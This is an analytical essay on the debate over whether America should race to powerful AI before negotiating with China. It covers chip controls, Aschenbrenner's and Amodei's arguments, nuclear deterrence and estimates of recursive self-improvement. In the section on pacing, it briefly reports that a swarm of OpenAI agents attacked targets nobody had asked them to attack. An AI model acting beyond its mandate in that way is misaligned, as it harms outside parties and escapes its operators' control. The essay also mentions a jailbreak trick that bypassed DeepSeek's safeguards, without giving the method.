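# Whether to Build Powerful AI First and Negotiate Afterwards

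## What a sprint is, and why the order of building and negotiating matters

Since about 2023, officials, company heads and scholars of international relations have disagreed about whether the United States and its allies should build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) first and negotiate international rules afterwards. The rival they have in mind is nearly always China, the only country besides the United States whose laboratories work close to the front of the field. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the Cold War.

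*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, compares the two main views. Supporters of building first expect the country that reaches the strongest AI to be able to dictate terms to everyone else. They doubt that a rival would keep a promise to hold back, so they want America and its allies to build it as fast as possible and settle the rules from overwhelming strength. Critics reply that such a sprint is necessary only if cooperation is impossible. They argue that where the two sides could agree and check on each other, a sprint causes the dangers it was meant to prevent: a rival that races too, an attack by a rival afraid of falling behind for good, or an accident with a system that nobody had time to make safe.

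### The technology and the chips

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at most intellectual work and can carry out long tasks on its own as well as answer questions. The term comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic and also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he thought it likely to arrive if AI kept improving with added computing power for only another year or two. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define in much the same way in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

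Superintelligence is a further step, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. Some arguments about racing hold only for superintelligence. If AI as good as a top engineer spread through economies gradually, as steam power did, other states could probably keep up, and Katzke and Futerman point out that the first country to have it would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

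The usual account of how one would lead to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds up. Some writers use the term more strictly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reserves it for full automation, with no human intervention needed, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it similarly. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses it more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for something already starting across the industry. The looser sense is more useful for thinking about a race between countries, because progress can speed up long before full automation, and a country that benefits from this earlier might pull away from a rival that had been only months behind.

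All of this runs on computing power, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips. A company with more of them can train more capable models and run those models for more users. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a briefing from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Part of the reason is export controls, which limit what companies may sell abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used them in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. BIS reinforced the restrictions a year later with the rules described in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access*. The American and Dutch governments also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, out of China.

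The early controls left a large gap. They covered the sale of chips but not their use, so a Chinese company could rent in a data centre abroad the same chips it could not buy. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there. BIS restricted this practice in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from China or another listed country more than a set amount of computing power. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026),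 the commerce secretary saw a higher than normal risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

### Where things stand in late 2026

American laboratories lead in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most advanced, and most estimates put the best Chinese models around six or seven months behind. China's strength is the number of its AI companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

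AI now does much of the work of AI research. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. People still choose the problems, though, and AI is weaker at original discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to find a training technique as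 good as one that human researchers had recently published, and the best attempts achieved 15% of its gains.

### What counts as a sprint

A sprint is a national or allied effort to reach powerful AI as fast as possible, before rivals do and before any binding agreement is in place. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman noted at the time that the idea had not yet changed policy much. Most of Washington wanted a general technological advantage over China, a broader and less hurried goal.

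That advantage is closer to what people mean by a lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Analysts measure it in months, typically by checking when American models first achieved the scores that the best Chinese models get today. A country can hold a lead without sprinting because its rivals are short of chips, and a country that is behind can still sprint. The lead also doesn't depend only on how hard each side works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they train on the answers of stronger American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If so, a month's delay in America may shorten the lead by less than a month, since Chinese laboratories would also have less to learn from.

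In a sprint, the government sets the aim and puts beating a rival state ahead of its companies' sales. Competition between companies can look similar from outside, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chase the same customers and investors, and would presumably do so if China had no AI industry. By that test, American conduct has been mixed. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", yet in January 2026 the government approved sales to China of the H200, one of the best chips made by the American company Nvidia. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect its own chip industry. The distinction offers only limited reassurance about safety, since commercial rivalry can hurry a laboratory as badly as a national programme would. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives rather than a government programme.

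Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work keeps up. Amodei called for it in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. In his version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. ChinaTalk points out that delaying a finished model's public release by a few months does not count as pacing, because the lab can keep building stronger models in the meantime.

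A country that paces alone can slow down only until it uses up its lead and a rival that hasn't slowed passes it. It therefore matters how large a lead is enough, but nobody seems to know. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. She suspects that their working answer is "the larger, the better", in which case no lead would ever be large enough to slow down.

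### Three possible orders

The first option is for the United States and its allies to build powerful AI, or superintelligence, with no agreement in force, and then offer or impose terms. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a version called the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains the lead and then offers other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for cooperation. The plan works best if the winner has a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose terms on every rival, including nuclear powers.

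Governments could also negotiate limits before anyone builds these systems. Katzke and Futerman list proposals that range from shared safety standards and controls on computing power to a single international project or a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence. All of them need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement without trusting them. Otherwise a signatory could attempt breakout, which means cheating or leaving the agreement and racing ahead before the others can respond. Washington and Beijing agreed in the spring of 2026 to begin talks on AI safety, but the talks have started slowly.

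The remaining option is to build and negotiate at the same time. Amodei now proposes to place independent evaluators inside the leading companies, coordinate standards and limits on speed among democracies, and seek an agreement with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. He adds that these steps need not come strictly in order, and Anthropic has committed to the first without waiting for anyone. A government could likewise keep its chip controls and general technological lead while negotiating limits on the most dangerous systems. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race to superintelligence, accept that a government can pursue a general technological advantage without joining one.

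The order affects what the talks can achieve. A government that negotiates before the outcome is clear has to offer its rivals something, because they can still race, attack or walk away. After winning, it may have to offer much less, but it must first get through a period in which its rivals can see defeat coming and still have time to act. Early negotiators also have to write rules for systems that nobody has seen. They would know far more about the technology if they waited, unless by then they had suffered a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse.

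### Two meanings of "destabilising"

Critics often call a sprint destabilising, a word strategists use in two senses. The first is arms-race instability, where an action gives a rival more reason to race. For example, Germany began building a large battle fleet in the late 1890s. Britain responded with more and better battleships, Germany then built more of its own, and by 1914 both had spent enormous sums without feeling any safer.

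A crisis is unstable when the countries involved have an incentive to strike first. If an enemy could destroy a missile on the ground, the missile's owner has a reason to fire it early in a crisis, and the enemy has a reason to destroy it before the owner can. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove the incentives for a first nuclear strike by giving priority to weapons that would survive one. Katzke and Futerman use that statement as a basis for understanding stability today.

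If Chinese leaders learned of an AI sprint, they could start their own. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how each side could then be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system so that the other does not go first. Chinese leaders might also consider a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war between nuclear powers over what looks like harmless research, but they do not rule it out, especially if one side's AI were visibly racing ahead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of such an attack.

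Reducing one kind of instability can worsen the other. Burying and dispersing data centres would make a first strike less tempting, but a rival that could no longer see inside them might well assume the worst and build faster.

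## The argument for building first and negotiating from strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the fullest case for building first in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China is titled "The Free World Must Prevail". He thought AGI might arrive around 2027 and lead quickly to superintelligence. He wanted the United States and its allies to get there well ahead of China, use part of the lead to make the technology safe, and then offer Beijing a deal. Amodei, Anthropic and the American government have since made versions of the same argument, though they disagree about what winning would bring.

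### What the winner could do

The argument starts from military power. Aschenbrenner expects a country with superintelligence to have billions of automated scientists and engineers, some of them working on weapons, and to make a century of military progress in under a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

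Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. None of these technologies exists, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. He also thinks a lead of only months might be enough if recursive self-improvement were fast, because AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

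Amodei is more cautious. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he suggests that powerful AI might track submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Better submarines would not solve another problem he raises, which is that a government facing conquest by a drone swarm might be unwilling to respond with nuclear weapons. An attacker might even take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so that a nuclear response never seemed justified. But he accepts that deterrence may survive all this, and says only that the stakes are too high to rely on it. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop an authoritarian country from winning, but a much weaker reason to think that America, if it won, could dictate terms to a nuclear-armed China.

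Both men fear a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and informers, who could refuse orders or turn on them. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police who obey one leader, AI that checks every citizen for signs of dissent, and lie detectors that almost never fail. Coups and uprisings, which have brought down earlier dictatorships, would become nearly impossible. He prefers democracies because they can find and correct their mistakes. He doesn't base this preference on their having better values, since he says he does not know what the right values are.

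Amodei wants democracies to be clearly ahead in AI because he fears repression as well as conquest. Even if each side's AI held the other's in check, autocracies could still use AI to hold down their own people, who would have no powerful AI with which to resist.

### Why a lead and not a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments believed in superintelligence strongly enough to take its dangers seriously, they would also believe that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to break out of any treaty and would suspect the other of planning to do so.

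He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially, but each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side very little. An agreement that left both sides with almost no warheads would have been far more fragile, because a small secret programme could have overturned the balance. Aschenbrenner thinks a limit on AI would be fragile in the same way, and that rapid changes in the technology would add to the problem. He prefers the precedent of nuclear non-proliferation. In his telling, America offered other countries help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for a system to stop the bomb from spreading, and backed the offer with military power.

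Amodei took a similar view of treaties in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, with so much money and military power at stake and no real means of enforcement. He later softened this position by proposing to seek an agreement with those governments.

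Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead is as much about safety as about power. He expects the builders of superintelligence to need to slow down at critical moments, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of recursive self-improvement, or by moving a large share of their computing power from making AI stronger to making it controllable. A country two years ahead of its rival could use part of its lead to do this, while a country two months ahead would not have enough time for either measure. He sees a close race as the main danger to safety and a wide American lead as the main, and perhaps only, remedy.

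Amodei makes a more modest version of this argument. He thinks denying China chips and chipmaking machines would slow it for a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips, but democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. Since companies within the democracies would still be racing each other, he also wants industry standards and regulation that bind all of them. Aschenbrenner omits this step when he compares a two-month lead with a two-year lead.

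### What the winner would offer

Aschenbrenner would approach China once the United States was clearly going to win decisively. Chinese leaders would know that they had lost the race and could only negotiate. America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He would make the offer partly to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western effort.

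Amodei proposed the entente strategy four months later in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy. AI helps whoever uses it, and better propaganda and surveillance may well favour dictators. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. The name "entente" comes from a RAND paper that had not yet been published.

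The coalition would gain its lead by securing its own supply of chips, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. Amodei asks for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", which the coalition might then make durable.

The coalition would use this lead to threaten and reward other countries at the same time. AI would give it military superiority, and it would offer a share of AI's benefits to one group of countries after another in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which America shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Each country that accepted would leave those still refusing more isolated. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would have few friends,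 no share of the benefits and a stronger military against them, and would do better to accept the same bargain and give up competing. The threat and the reward would work better together than alone, because the threat makes refusal dangerous and the reward gives a government something to show for backing down. Amodei says balancing them would take extraordinarily wise decisions.

He calls the world he hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left.

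Aschenbrenner promises to leave China's government alone, and China's leaders might accept that as the best offer available to them. Amodei expects democracies with superior AI to win the "information war", perhaps by offering AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines every dissident with an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević. China's leaders would probably see Amodei's offer as a slow way of losing power, and the coalition would need far more leverage to make them accept it.

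### How to get far enough ahead

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that a wide American lead was not assured, because China could catch up by building more and by stealing. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He also thought American laboratories were so badly protected that Chinese spies could steal their best methods, or a finished model, with little difficulty. China might then reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions. His most urgent demand was therefore for Washington to lock down the laboratories within a year or two.

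By 2026 chips had turned out to be the tighter limit. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis that expected the Chinese firm Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the chip shortage a main constraint. Anthropic also argues that the gap compounds. Researchers find better training methods by running experiments, which need chips, and AI now does more and more of this research, so the country with more chips should also get better methods.

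According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones despite a shortage of chips by smuggling restricted chips or renting them abroad. They also train on the answers of American models, a practice known as distillation, and Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. It thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they cut off both the supply of chips and distillation.

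The paper describes two versions of 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, Washington has acted, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. The gap is growing, so China will not match the newest ones until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI. Allies and talented researchers gather around the United States, which strengthens it further, and Washington has a great deal of leverage in asking Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

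In the other version, Washington has left the gaps open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to work in its economy and armed forces faster than America has. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap, good-enough models in data centres across poorer countries, and democracies have gained no security advantage from developing the technology first. China does well in this scenario without having the best models. Aschenbrenner thinks the quality of the strongest system decides nearly everything, whereas Anthropic counts it as the most important of four areas of competition, alongside adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic also rejects the idea that one side will reach a point where it has won for good.

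The first scenario is demanding, since the lead Anthropic wants is roughly two to four times today's. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres partly closes one route, but smuggling and distillation remain. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these restrictions, because it competes with the laboratories it wants to cut off. That doesn't make its analysis wrong, and Amodei was already arguing for chip controls on strategic grounds in 2024.

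Anthropic's argument that a lead improves safety is less developed. The company warns that companies in a close race will release models without enough testing, and that governments will hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. It supports this mainly with evidence about Chinese practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models spreading, but they do not show that American companies would take more care if their lead were longer.

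### The official American position

The American government has made the argument in a simpler form. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending a Manhattan-style programme to race to AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that at least match humans in every kind of thinking and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than most definitions. They wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and let the government sign multiyear contracts with them. The original Manhattan Project built its own secret laboratories and factories, so the proposal resembles it more in urgency and money than in method. The recommendation had support from both parties, because *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland,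 2024) reports that the commissioners approved their whole report unanimously.

The Trump administration put the race at the centre of its policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement in which Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration's reason, given on its *AI Action Plan* website, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence or a defeated rival, because America would shape the rules mostly by winning customers. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on American chips and models will probably follow American technical rules as well, whether or not it signs an agreement.

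Trump's own remarks in September 2026 were blunter. He had already rejected warnings that AI might threaten humanity and said his priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). The day after Amodei called for pacing, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he said America was leading and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but named none, blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks. The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he added on the flight home that AI would do far more good than bad. Mike Johnson, the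 Speaker of the House, asked for some guardrails but called losing the American edge a threat to national security.

Trump did not explain what winning would consist of or what he would offer the losing side. Aschenbrenner and Amodei explain both, which makes their argument easier to test.

### The argument in six premises

The case for building first and negotiating afterwards depends on six claims, some of which its supporters leave unstated.

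1. The winner gains a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner states this outright and includes rivals with nuclear weapons. Amodei presents it as a serious possibility, strengthened by the risk that whoever leads in self-improving AI will keep pulling away. Anthropic claims less, since it sees a continuing contest in which a large lead brings leverage. Trump asserts the premise without saying how it would come true.

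2. No agreement can bind rivals beforehand. Aschenbrenner gives the fullest argument for this, from the ease of breakout. Amodei stated it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, while the entente strategy only implies it, by bringing the worst adversaries into the bargain last. Anthropic does not hold it in this form. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety now, but thinks they will go best when America is far ahead, and it calls a lead a prerequisite for favourable terms.

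3. The United States and its allies can win by enough. All three state this with a condition attached. Aschenbrenner's condition is that laboratories protect their secrets, and for Amodei and Anthropic it is mainly that China does not get the chips. "Enough" can also mean two things. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough for military dominance, but he wants something like two years for safety.

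4. Rivals will not attack in the meantime. Nobody argues for this, although the plan fails without it. Amodei and Anthropic leave it unstated: Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression, but that applies only once the lead exists. Aschenbrenner comes close to denying it. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", because countries that are falling behind will have only a limited time in which to disable the leader's data centres. He also thinks a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could coincide with the final stage of the race.

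5. The leader can spend its lead on safety. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both say so. They also need the leader to be willing to slow down while a rival is catching up, and that part is mostly implied. Anthropic argues from the other direction, that a close race discourages care. Trump's remarks point to a different idea, in which victory reduces the danger and nobody has to slow down on the way.

6. The winner can and will turn its strength into a settlement that lasts and that others can accept. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both describe such a settlement, and Anthropic expects at least more cooperation from Beijing. They are less sure that the winner will behave well. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he hopes that America's constitutional tradition will prevent this. Amodei lists democracies among the possible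 abusers of AI and wants firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda.

The first premise affects nearly all the others. If a few months' lead would decide everything, Aschenbrenner is right that both sides would be strongly tempted to break a treaty, but a rival that saw itself losing would also have its strongest reason to attack. If Anthropic's milder view is correct, that risk is lower, but Beijing also has less reason to accept American terms, because a country two years behind in a contest with no finish line can refuse to sign and keep trying to catch up.

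## How large an advantage the winner would have

The plan to win first and negotiate afterwards needs a winner strong enough to impose terms on China. But China could lose every conventional battle and still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. The winner would have to find a way to stop those weapons, or convince China's leaders that it had found one.

### Ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent

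Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons, in submarines at sea and on lorries that move around on land, so that enough should survive a surprise attack to hit back. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a country would have to take it away.

The winner could start by finding its opponent's hidden weapons. Submarines and mobile launchers leave faint traces, and AI might combine satellite images, sonar and intercepted messages well enough to locate all of them at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that a country that knew where its opponent's weapons were could attack with a much lower risk of retaliation. A cyberattack could cut the links between a government and its missile crews, or damage the weapons themselves, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Missile defence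 would then intercept anything the opponent still launched. All of this depends on faster weapons research.

The methods would also work better together. If a first strike and a cyberattack together stopped 95% of an enemy's missiles, the interceptors would only have to stop the remaining 5%.

### Why deterrence might survive

In a chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of this would work well enough. Before nuclear weapons, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could threaten the people behind it. A nuclear power can destroy cities without winning a battle, so defeat on the battlefield does not leave it helpless. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion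 very unlikely. The United States has thousands more warheads but has failed to make Kim Jong Un give his up. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, a wider margin than AI would plausibly give America over China. The comparison is imperfect, though, because North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles.

Fearon thinks a disarming first strike is too complicated to trust. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work the first time, without a full rehearsal. AI could produce better simulations, but no one could check its estimate of success, so a president who relied on it would be risking American cities. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond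 any computer. The defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

He expects defenders to find ways to counter cyberattacks and missile defences too. They can isolate their nuclear controls from other networks more strictly than they do now, and send orders in codes from printed tables. The effects of even a successful attack on communications would probably wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with bombs or a coup. To get around missile defences, a country could use hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities and leave them there. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, China could move its missile submarines to Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

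Fearon considers a perfect first strike and a perfect defence separately, but an attacker would combine them, and then neither would need to be perfect. His best reply is that smuggled bombs would escape both. He admits that he has no reply to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and he compares arguing about such powers to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. This is a fair complaint about the debate, but Amodei worries about a milder version of the same idea, that AI might manipulate the people who run nuclear weapons, and Fearon's countermeasures do little against it.

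Fearon's argument also depends on time. Defenders need to notice a threat and respond before the attacker is ready, and China has less room for error than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. Some responses, such as building new submarines, are slow. Others are quick and don't require advanced AI, but they are frightening. For example, a missile that needs no contact after launch is hard to hack but also impossible to recall. Fearon accepts that states trying to restore their deterrent could create new dangers. An American attempt to gain a decisive advantage could therefore fail and still leave nuclear weapons in more dangerous hands or places.

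If Fearon is right, better AI could still help the winner seize or defend territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. China would probably accept a very high risk to save its own government and a much lower one to avoid a safety inspection. Aschenbrenner's offer to leave the Chinese government alone therefore makes more sense than a plan to bring democracy to China. But Aschenbrenner expects to make that offer from a position of total superiority, which Fearon doubts is possible.

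### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether being first means being far enough ahead. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that some level gives its owner power over everyone at the level below. Progress may instead be smooth, so that level 30 would dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Arriving first would then matter much less than the size of the lead.

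Those who hope for a large gap expect it to come from recursive self-improvement. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI starts to make research five times faster. In the six months its rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes 6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the old pace. Its lead has grown from six months of progress to 30.

The rival is still only six months behind on the calendar. If it gets the same speed-up when it reaches the leader's starting point, it will cover those 30 months of progress in another six. But on any given day, the leader's AI is now much better than the rival's. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives each side's progress after six months, measured from the leader's starting point in months of work at the old pace.

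| Assumption | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research becomes 5 times faster | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Research becomes 1.9 times faster | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Research becomes 1.5 times faster | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 times faster, but the rival steals the leader's latest model after three months and has as many chips | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The same theft, but the rival's chips allow only a twofold speed-up | 30 | 21 | 9 |

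With a speed-up of 1.5 times, the leader gains only three months on top of its original six. Theft can remove the gap. In the last row, the thief takes the leader's first 15 months of progress at once, but then falls behind again because it can't run as many copies of the model. Having more chips would therefore partly protect a lead even after a theft.

The example also favors the leader by assuming that the rival gets no help from AI until it reaches the starting point. If AI already made the rival's research 1.5 times as fast, the rival would get there in four months, and the leader would have made only 20 months of progress by then.

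Turning research into weapons takes more time. If a new weapon took three years to go from design to service, both armed forces would spend those three years with weapons designed before the speed-up. The 30-month gap would still appear in their weapons eventually, but the rival would have three years' warning. It would also have each design only six months after the leader, so it could catch up if its factories put designs into service six months faster. Fearon expects the greatest military benefits of AI to go to whoever makes its defence industry much more efficient, which he thinks depends more on government and society than on AI. China, the world's largest manufacturer, might do well at this. Cyberattack is an exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon accepts that a country able to find every flaw in its own networks while disabling its enemy's could gain a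 great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while.

Nobody has yet measured a fivefold speed-up. The best evidence is still the rough doubling at Anthropic described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the rate of improvement on a combined index of tests since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. Those reports came from informal polls and interviews, and the model was new. Still, they suggest that research as a whole speeds up much less than the people doing it feel they do.

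The speed-up may rise above 1.9. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Forecasters have also guessed too low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

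A much larger speed-up would widen the leader's advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the risk of losing control of AI to rise when it improves very quickly. They point out that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI.

### The American lead in late 2026

The usual estimate of six or seven months comes from comparing test scores. The most thorough comparison, according to ChinaTalk, is by the research organisation Epoch AI and gives an average of about seven months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a similar approach in April 2026 and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

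The method has weaknesses, most of which make the lead look smaller than it is. Epoch counts from the day a company releases a model, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months first, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download, many of which are Chinese, with the best closed ones on 17 tests. The gap is eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth.

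The lead can almost disappear on everyday work. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the results worked fully, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 built its site for $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A test that nearly every model passes is weak evidence of who could invent a better submarine detector, but it helps explain why reports that China has caught up appear alongside estimates that it is seven months behind.

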